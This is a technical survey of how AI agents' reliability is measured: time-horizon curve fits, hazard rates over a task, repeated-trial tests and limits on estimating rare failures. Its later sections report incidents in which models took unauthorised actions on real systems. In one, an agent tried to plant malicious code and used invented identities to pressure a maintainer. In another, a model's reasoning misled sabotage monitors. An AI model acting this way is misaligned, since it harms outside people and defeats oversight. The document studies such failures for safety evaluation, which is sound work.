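The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines fail and how long patients survive, adds a second parameter:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and κ determines how the hazard rate changes over time. The rate is constant when κ = 1, and the formula reduces to Ord's. The rate falls when κ is below 1 and rises when κ is above 1. With κ = 0.6, it falls by 24% each time the elapsed human time doubles.

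In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. His estimates of κ were 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 39 min | 1 min 44 s | 6% |
| 0.9 | 34 min | 1 min 5 s | 9% |
| 0.6 | 18 min | 6 s | 20% |
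| 0.37 | 6 min | 0.08 s | 31% |

At κ = 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it. The agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-hazard model predicts.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this correction to his own model in February 2026. He did so because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. But each point on the curve comes from a different set of tasks, so the hazard rate may not fall during a single attempt.

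Ord also notes that κ has stayed close to 0.6 as models have improved, while s has grown. Increasing s lengthens the horizons at every success rate by the same factor. Consistent with this, the 50% and 80% horizons in the original study doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days respectively.

The Weibull curve also fits METR's human data well in the middle of the range. With κ = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it predicts a success rate of 22% at 12 hours. But it also implies that people can reach 99% success only on tasks that take them less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any real task. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to another task, which makes their measured success rate on short tasks lower than it would be in normal work.

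The available data aren't enough to determine which two-parameter curve is right. According to Ord, the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he finds the Weibull somewhat more plausible on other grounds. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

### How far the choice of curve moves the result

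In METR's March note, Barry tests how much METR's results depend on such choices, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6. When he changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

This happens because the fit heavily penalises failures on tasks where the curve predicts almost certain success. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9% success, but by only 2.3 if it predicted 90%. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the fit reduces the penalty by flattening the whole curve. The flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

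Barry tried eleven alternatives, which address the problem in different ways:

- Some change the curve. One gives all models the same slope, one caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and others use a Weibull curve or a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly.
- Some change the penalty for a wrong prediction. Two minimise squared errors, so that no single failure can cost more than 1. Another allows a model's trials at the same task to share a success probability that differs from the curve's prediction.
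- Four follow the observed success rates without assuming a formula, for example by averaging over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Barry also tested how well each method predicted results for task families left out of the fit. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, but several others, including METR's standard curve and the Weibull, did nearly as well. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicts better than separate slopes. Replacing the straight line with their flexible curve further improved the predictions on all 12 measures they used.

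The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Publicly available tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and leaving them out lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from five research engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

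Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raises its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Barry warns that the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

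The note lists corrected horizons and percentage changes for several curves. The next table includes the uncorrected values calculated from these for Opus 4.6 on Time Horizon 1.1. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, so the values in the last column come from extending each curve to that level.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12 h | 70 min | 19 s |
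| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 77 min | 11 s |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 96 min | 2 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 68 min | 8 s |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of about 1.4 at both 50% and 80%, and by a factor of about 16 at 99%. Across all the methods that Barry considers reasonable, they differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Ord's original model fits this agent poorly. Given a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, more than twice as long as any value in the table.

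The 50% horizon is less sensitive to the choice of curve because it normally lies in the middle of the data, where results on both shorter and longer tasks constrain the curve. Opus 4.6 is a difficult case because its 50% horizon is close to the upper end of the suite. The choice of curve generally matters less for other models. A 99% horizon lies among the shortest tasks, where the difference between curves depends on a few failures on very easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, all four values of the 99% horizon fall among tasks of two minutes or less, many of which are single-step questions that involve little of the work an agent does on a long task.

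METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

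## What repeated trials reveal about failure on long tasks

The Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's data drop steeply over short tasks and then flatten, so an agent's success rate falls less with each extra hour a task takes a human. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. But the curves would also flatten if some long tasks were easy for the agent and made up most of the long tasks it completes.

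Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent and the other half are easy. On a hard task, an attempt that has not yet failed always has a 50% chance of failing in the next hour of human time. On an easy task, the chance is always 8.3%.

| Task length | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 29% |
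| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 9% |

The agent's risk of failure on any one task stayed the same over time, but the risk calculated from the success rates for all tasks combined appears to fall from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the eighth. This happens because hard tasks account for 35% of the successes at one hour but less than 1% at eight.

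Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay, before he accepted that hazard rates decline. He warned that the hazard rate could be constant for each task and still not look constant in the average.

### What a second trial adds

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by running each task twice. In the example, the agent succeeds in both trials at a two-hour task with probability 0.25² = 6% if the task is hard and 0.84² = 71% if it is easy. The average is 38%, which is also the agent's success rate in a single trial at four-hour tasks. The two rates match for any mixture of hard and easy tasks because, with a constant hazard, two attempts at a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task of the same difficulty.

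If the hazard falls during a task, an agent is less likely to succeed twice at a two-hour task than once at a four-hour task, because it has to get through the riskier early part twice. If the hazard rises, the two shorter successes are more likely, because starting afresh avoids the riskier later part.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November, turns this comparison into a test. The model gives a task that takes a person time t the success probability

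ρ = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Z is how hard a task is for its length, and it varies between tasks. The scale s and the exponent k work like s and κ in the Weibull curve, so the hazard within a task rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. The number of trials, written k in pass^k, is written r here to avoid confusion with this exponent.

The probability of r successes in r independent trials is

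ρ^r = exp(−r × Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (r^(1/k) × t/s)^k),

which is the probability of a single success on an equally hard task that is r^(1/k) times as long. Because this is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average over tasks. If S(t) is the single-trial success rate at length t, then

pass^r(t) = S(r^(1/k) × t).

Three hypothetical agents have the same single-trial curve, which is logistic with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 0.8. They differ only in k and in how widely task difficulty varies.

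| k | Hazard within a task | One success, 2-hour tasks | Two successes, 2-hour tasks | 50% horizon for two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 50% | 33% | 50 min |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% | 60 min |
| 2 | Rising | 50% | 43% | 85 min |

An evaluator can work backwards from such data to find k. If the agent succeeds twice on 43% of two-hour tasks, the evaluator finds the task length at which it succeeds once on 43% of tasks. Here that length is 2.83 hours, 1.41 times as long. Since 1.41 is 2^0.5, 1/k is 0.5 and k is 2. Zhao reports estimates as 1/k, so values below 1 indicate a rising hazard and values above 1 a falling one.

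*Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats the gap between pass^r and the r-th power of the single-trial success rate as a warning sign, and Zhao uses the size of that gap as a measurement.

A single-trial curve sets only a lower limit on k. Zhao proves that any k of at least β can produce a logistic curve with slope β. If the model is right, the hazard could therefore be falling, constant or rising when β is below 1, but must be rising when β is above 1. β is below 1 exactly when the 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported ratios of four to six, which mostly leave all three possibilities open.

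The same limit applies to Hamilton's Weibull fits. Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but widely varying difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to single trials had a shape of 0.53, further below 1 than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton estimated for leading agents.

### The reanalysis of METR's trials

Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's trial-level data, the older with 170 tasks and the newer with 228. The analysis covers 33 models from the older release and 20 from the newer, each of which had attempted at least 60 tasks more than once. The intervals come from resampling task families at random, as in METR's method.

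Trials that start at about the same time may share a server fault, which would make their results agree more often. Under this method, that agreement would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also sorted trials into batches, starting a new batch after any gap of an hour, and compared only trials from different batches. The table gives the estimates of 1/k from those comparisons, with 95% intervals, for what Zhao calls frontier models, which are those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in that release. A dash means the model was not in that group or had too few trials in different batches.

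| Model | 1/k, older release | 1/k, newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

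For GPT-5 in the older release, 2^0.30 is about 1.23, so two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on a 74-minute task. With a constant hazard, they would have been as likely as one success on a 120-minute task.

All five intervals in the older release are below 1, as are three of the five in the newer one. The older release's single-trial curves for o3 and GPT-5 already had estimated slopes slightly above 1, which also suggests a rising hazard.

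Zhao analyzed more than 600 combinations of model and method and found no model whose interval lay entirely above 1, so these data do not support a falling hazard. But Zhao points out that failing to detect a falling hazard is not evidence against one, and the combinations reuse the same trials, so each adds little independent evidence.

The result is less stable in the newer release. When Zhao uses all pairs of trials, nine of the release's ten frontier models have intervals entirely below 1. With only the tasks that METR timed people on, none of the ten do. Only six of the models have enough data on tasks whose length a researcher estimated, and none of those six has an interval entirely below 1 either.

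Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also change. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median 1/k is 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Both subsets oddly give higher values than the full set, although the three medians don't cover exactly the same models. METR timed most of the short tasks but few of the longest, so the mix of the two kinds changes with length. Zhao shows that this can move the estimate in either direction. Errors in the human times are another possible cause.

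According to the preprint, AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao, the only author, reports personally checking the proofs and results. Readers can verify the central formula themselves in two lines of algebra. The intervals depend on a long chain of code, which Zhao has published.

### A long task as a short one continued

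Interpreting k as something that happens during an attempt requires assuming that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption because each task appears at only one length.

The estimates are hard to believe if this assumption is taken literally. A 1/k of 0.30 means that k is about 3.3, so the hazard would grow almost fivefold each time the elapsed human time doubled. It is more plausible that GPT-5 can do some tasks and not others. An agent that lacks a skill fails every trial of a task that needs it. If an agent either always succeeded or always failed at each task, one success would guarantee a second, so 1/k would be 0 and k would be infinite, even though the agent's work never got worse as it went along. Zhao similarly suggests that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person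 needs for it.

Several other assumptions matter too:

- The spread of difficulty has to be the same at every length. Suppose an agent has a success probability of 0.9 on half of the one-hour tasks and 0.1 on the rest, and 0.25 on every two-hour task. It succeeds twice on 41% of one-hour tasks, well above the 25% for one success at two hours, so the method reports a rising hazard even if the hazard within every task is constant.
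- Trials at the same task have to be independent. In the older release, the leftover correlation between trials would have to be at least 0.57 to bring a frontier model's estimate up to 1. Zhao's test for extra correlation within batches found none, but in simulations it detected a correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. Comparing different batches doesn't help if the same fault affects all of them.
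- METR must not have repeated hard long tasks more or less often than other tasks. In one of Zhao's artificial examples, selection of this kind raised the estimate of 1/k from 1 to 1.73.
- The single-trial curve has to be logistic. Zhao shows that the test can do without the Weibull shape for the hazard, but the estimates still depend on the logistic curve.

Random errors in the human times would mostly push 1/k upwards, so they would hide a rising hazard instead of creating one. As a partial check, the formula should also give the same k for three successes as for two. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one. That is more than chance alone should produce, though only one of the eight was a frontier model.

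Testing the main assumption requires running the same task at several lengths. An evaluator could cut a long task after one, two and four hours of human work, give each version its own grader, and run the agent many times on each. If the agent passes the one-hour version 80% of the time, a constant hazard would give pass rates of 64% at two hours and 41% at four. The four-hour rate would be above 41% if the hazard fell as the task went on, and below it if the hazard rose. Because all the versions come from one task, differences between tasks could not explain the result.

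With 20 trials, the standard error at four hours would be 11 points, so the evaluator would have to combine results from many tasks. Zhao also suggests planting errors partway through, to separate self-conditioning from recovery. Sinha and colleagues did follow one task as it grew longer in their adding experiment, but that task needed no planning and the models could not get stuck.

### Unanimous trials and the fitted horizon

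Zhao's low values of 1/k reflect the unanimity that Nguyen and Fithian found in the newer release, in 83% of sets of repeated trials instead of the predicted 60% or so. When trials at a task usually agree, the later ones add little information. If the results of any two trials have correlation c, then n trials are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. With c = 0.5, six trials are worth 1.7 and 24 trials are worth 1.9. A fit that counted every trial in full would give a task with 24 trials four times the weight of a task with six, for almost no extra evidence. METR avoids this by making a task's weight independent of its number of trials. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the correlation from the data, so that extra trials count for a little more, but not much.

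The fuller model changes the 50% horizon mainly for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the fitted curves hardly change. Correlation between trials is probably not the main reason for the shifts, because the curves bend in the same way in a simpler version that treats all trials as independent. Both versions allow for the flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

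### The horizon for four successes

Success in every trial matters much more to someone who needs an agent to work every time. In *The reliability gap*, a preprint from October 2026, Merlet Echavarría fitted curves to how often models succeed in all four trials. According to Zhao, the 50% horizon for four successes averaged 2.33 times shorter than the single-trial horizon in METR's older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. At those ratios, a single-trial horizon of two hours would shrink to about 52 or 50 minutes.

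If tasks of the same length were equally hard, the single-trial curve would imply a much larger drop. An agent needs an 84% chance of success on each trial to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On a logistic curve with β = 0.8, the 84% horizon is about an eighth of the 50% horizon, or 15 minutes in this example. The measured drop is smaller because the agent's successes are concentrated on tasks it solves nearly every time.

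In Zhao's model, the ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard would give a ratio of 4. Ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to 1/k values of 0.61 and 0.63. Merlet Echavarría presents the ratio as a gap in reliability and does not draw conclusions about hazards.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which also affects what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, uses a statistical model in which each task's difficulty varies around the average for its length, and distinguishes two horizons. The *typical* 80% horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length, which may be much harder or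 easier than average.

Suppose the typical task at some length has a success probability of 0.80, or log-odds of 1.4. A third of the tasks at that length have those odds, a third have log-odds 3 points higher, and a third have log-odds 3 points lower. Their success probabilities are 0.80, 0.99 and 0.17, which average 0.65. The average is below 0.80 because an easy task's probability can be at most 0.20 higher than the typical task's, while a hard task's can be up to 0.80 lower.

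When the typical success probability is 0.50, the easy and hard tasks balance, so the typical and marginal 50% horizons are the same. If that horizon is two hours and β = 0.8 for each task, the typical 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal 80% horizon is about 3.5 minutes.

Moss found an even larger gap between the typical and marginal horizons in METR's data, about a factor of ten. The gap was larger still for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR reports something close to the typical horizon, and so overstates the length of tasks agents can complete at 80% reliability by roughly ten times.

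Kwa disputed that conclusion in the discussion under the post, replying that METR fits its curve to every trial of every task near a given length, both hard and easy, so its result is closer to the marginal horizon. Barry agreed. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's horizons are typical ones, but doubted that they are marginal ones either.

The size of the marginal horizon is still disputed. For one recent AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa got a marginal 80% horizon of 5 minutes from Moss's results, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry's similar model, which also used the marginal definition, gave 80% horizons for recent AI models that were about twice as long as METR's.

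Barry guesses that the difference comes from tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated. Moss's model includes these tasks when it measures how much difficulty varies, so a task with a badly estimated length is counted as unusually hard or easy. Barry's horizons use only tasks with measured times. If he is right, much of the factor of ten comes from errors in the human times rather than real differences in difficulty.

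### How far the analyses agree

All four analyses use METR's tasks, and the two releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 trials. For the newer release, Merlet Echavarría's ratio implies a 1/k of 0.63, and Zhao's median is 0.66. This agreement mainly confirms that both did their calculations correctly. It is weak evidence that agents would behave the same way on other work.

In all the analyses, tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a given agent. In the three that use repeated trials, trials of the same task also have the same outcome far more often than the success curve alone would predict. This undermines Ord's inference from a flattening curve to a falling hazard, because varied difficulty can flatten the curve by itself. The case for a rising hazard is weaker, because only Zhao makes it and it depends on treating a long task as a continuation of a short one.

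Whether the hazard rises or falls in the newer release and how long the marginal 80% horizon is both depend on how METR obtained its human times. Timing people on more of the long tasks would therefore do more to settle these questions than running the agents again. Khanal and colleagues' repeated trials on shorter and longer tasks would also help, because they would allow a rough version of Zhao's comparison on tasks that METR did not choose.

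## Estimating rare successes and rare failures

A few trials per task are enough to estimate roughly where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, but safety decisions often depend on rates much closer to zero. A model that completes a serious cyberattack once in 200 attempts is dangerous if an attacker can make 200 attempts. An agent that deletes the wrong database once in 10,000 jobs will do it about 100 times in a million jobs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

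### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent causes harm with the same probability q in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all stay clean is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the rate at which that chance is only 5%, so

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) = −3.00.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, which gives

upper limit ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a harmful failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 further uses would produce at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.997^1000 = 95%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who sees one failure, with no others, would need about 1,580 trials in total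 to bring the limit back to 0.3%.

A failure is 95% likely only if the failure rate is as high as its upper limit. If every value of q was equally plausible before the test, the chance that m further uses are all clean after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 1,000 clean trials and 1,000 further uses, that is about 50%. This chance would be higher if there were good reasons beforehand to expect a very low failure rate.

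The same limit applies to successes. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the simulated network attack in ten runs, but the exact upper limit on its success rate is still 26%. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### When clean trials count for less

A thousand trials may consist of 20 trials at each of 50 tasks. If each task either always triggers the failure or never does, repeating it adds no information, and the limit is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. When no trial fails, the evaluator can't estimate this dependence, because the results are all the same whether or not the trials are related. Without other evidence, the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of trials.

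A record can also be clean because nobody looked for the failures or recognised them. If the checks catch a share d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(d × n), so checks that miss half the failures double the limit. Anthropic ran into this problem when it investigated misconfigured cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

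Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because the model's reasoning described the real internet as a simulation and the monitors accepted that description.

More trials can't correct for test conditions that differ from use. Suppose 1% of an agent's jobs involve a situation that never appears in testing, and the agent fails harmfully in 10% of those jobs, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. A million clean test trials would put the upper limit on that rate at 0.0003%, which is more than 300 times too low. For example, Anthropic had never tested with a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

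Tests can also overstate a risk. In Anthropic's simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The engineers had designed the exercise to reproduce a known failure. Estimating a rate for ordinary use from the 30% figure would require knowing how often users put an agent in a similar position, and Anthropic expects this to be rare.

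### Actions, runs and incidents

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a failure that can be counted in several ways. AISI staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and the investigators recorded 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

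| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 0.16 |

The 0.16 in the last row is the average number of actions per run, not the probability that a run is affected. It would be the same if one run had contained all 19 actions and the other 121 had contained none. An operator can use the share of affected runs to estimate how often a run will need intervention, but the number of actions is a better guide to how much work it will take to trace and undo the effects.

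Neither count gives the number of independent failures. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, the chance of a gap as large as the one between 9 of 43 runs and 1 of 35 would be about 2% by Fisher's exact test. But the test assumes that runs are independent, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than that.

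The clean runs are not very reassuring either. If the five other models had the same failure rate, 44 independent clean runs would put the upper limit on that rate at 6.6%. But the models averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs of a single model are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

A failure rate should count only trials in which the failure could have happened. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, four of which attacked the same target. The wider scan covered 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of one run in 69 million. The first scan found six of these runs among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. Neither rate measures the risk for a run that has internet access and an attack to carry out, because most of the transcripts came from other situations.

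AISI's 8% has a narrower denominator, but it was measured under unusual conditions. The agents had open internet access, the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

### Results that n trials per task cannot separate

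When tasks differ in difficulty, an evaluator who has run each task twice generally cannot determine how many tasks an attacker could complete with ten or a hundred attempts at each. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n trials per task generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

Two trials per task give the shares of tasks with zero, one and two successes. These shares depend only on the averages of ρ and ρ² across tasks, where ρ is a task's success probability. The share with two successes is the average of ρ², and the share with one is the average of 2(ρ − ρ²). Pass@10 depends on the average of (1 − ρ)^10, which also involves the averages of ρ³ through ρ^10. Two trials per task don't determine those higher averages.

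Suppose agent X always fails on half of the tasks and succeeds with probability 0.2 on each of the rest. Agent Y succeeds with probability 0.05 on each of 80% of the tasks and with probability 0.3 on each of the other 20%. For both agents, the success probability ρ averages 0.10 across tasks, and ρ² averages 0.02.

| | No success in 2 trials | One success | Two successes | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
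| Agent X | 82% | 16% | 2% | 45% | 50% |
| Agent Y | 82% | 16% | 2% | 52% | 99.5% |

We could not tell the agents apart from two trials on each of a million tasks, even though with 100 attempts at each task, one can do half the tasks and the other nearly all of them. A third trial per task would separate them in principle, but it would take thousands of tasks, because the share of tasks with any given number of successes would differ by less than half a percentage point between the agents.

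The theorem has an exception when the two trials always agree on every task. Every success probability must then be 0 or 1, so pass@k is the same for all k. The theorem also assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a population and that the evaluator uses only how often each number of successes occurs. On a fixed list of tasks, each task's own trials can estimate its success probability, though two trials give a very poor estimate.

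Singh and Singh measured the size of the problem on public data with 10,000 language model samples per task. They calculated the results an evaluator would have seen with only 16 or 64 samples per task, then found the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts consistent with those results. The table gives the share of tasks still unsolved.

| Benchmark and model | From 10,000 samples | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
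|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

At n = 16, the ends of the range differ by a factor of 1.5 on CodeContests and more than 2,600 on MATH with the larger model. Most of the uncertainty comes from tasks with success probabilities between about 0.1% and 6%, which the model would rarely solve in 16 attempts but often in 1,000. The width of the range doesn't depend only on the number of such tasks. In GSM8K, the only such task is easy to isolate because the model solved it 13 times in 10,000, while its success rate on all the others was above 20%.

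The narrow ranges at n = 64 hold only if the evaluator knows the exact share of tasks with each number of successes. With a real sample of tasks, those shares are uncertain too, and Singh and Singh give a simple interval that allows for this. If a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks unsolved after n trials runs from a to b, the share unsolved after k trials lies between a^(k/n) and b. The upper end assumes that further attempts solve no new tasks. The lower end assumes that all tasks are equally hard, so every further n attempts solve the same proportion of the remaining tasks. For MATH with the smaller model and 16 trials per task, the interval typically runs from practically zero to 42%.

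They propose a reporting standard based on this distinction. For k up to n, evaluators should report the direct estimate. For larger k, evaluators should state the exact target and how they sampled, and give the range that the data allow without a model of task difficulty. They should label any more precise figure as a forecast that depends on such a model, and report how well the forecast predicted results that were not used to fit the model.

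### Power laws in repeated sampling

Forecasts beyond n replace the missing information with an assumption about how difficulty varies. The best-known one comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who sampled many solutions per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. The curves often followed

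−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and benchmark. A curve of this form through those two points would put pass@10,000 at 76%. But if 40% of the tasks were entirely beyond the model, pass@10,000 could not exceed 60%, and the result at 250 samples is compatible with that too.

The failure rate on a single task falls much faster than a power law. At ρ = 0.5, for example, it halves with every extra attempt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slower decline in the average failure rate by the mix of success probabilities across tasks. If these are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with success probabilities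 below about 1/k, and each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about a tenth as many.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b for large k only if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to ρ^(b−1). They found roughly this shape for a family of small models on 128 maths problems and for most of the larger models on 159 harmful prompts. One version of Llama 3 was an exception. Repeated attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the decline, and the failure rate fell faster than a power law.

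The forecast is weak because the curve at large k depends on the tasks that the model almost never solves, and a small number of trials measures those tasks worst. Singh and Singh construct two smooth difficulty distributions that produce the same results for n trials but follow power laws with different exponents.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical objections to fitting a line on logarithmic scales. The estimates for different values of k are not independent, because they come from the same samples, and they have different variances. The power law may also begin only at values of k beyond those measured. The paper instead assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits the parameters to the number of successes on each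 task. Its forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results from 10,000 samples per problem.

For agents X and Y, the beta distribution that fits the two-trial results exactly has parameters 0.8 and 7.2. It predicts a pass@10 of 50% and a pass@100 of 89%. The pass@10 prediction is close for both agents, but the pass@100 prediction is 39 points too high for X and 11 points too low for Y. An evaluator could not detect these errors from the two-trial results.

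Singh and Singh found a similar mix of good and bad forecasts in the public data. When fitted to 64 samples per task, the beta model overestimated the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts by 6% to 43% on three of the four benchmark and model combinations. On GSM8K, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, but the data supported 0.09% to 0.38%. The prediction was too low because a smooth curve fitted to many easy tasks did not account for one very hard task.

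Kazdan and colleagues also recommend spending more trials on the tasks that look hardest. In their formula for the best allocation, the number of trials per task peaks at a success probability of 1/(2k), so an evaluator interested in pass@100 would give the most trials to tasks that the model solves about once in 200 attempts. In simulations, this helped most when a few tasks were very hard and the rest were easy. All these forecasts assume independent attempts, so they don't cover an agent that learns from earlier failures.

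### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

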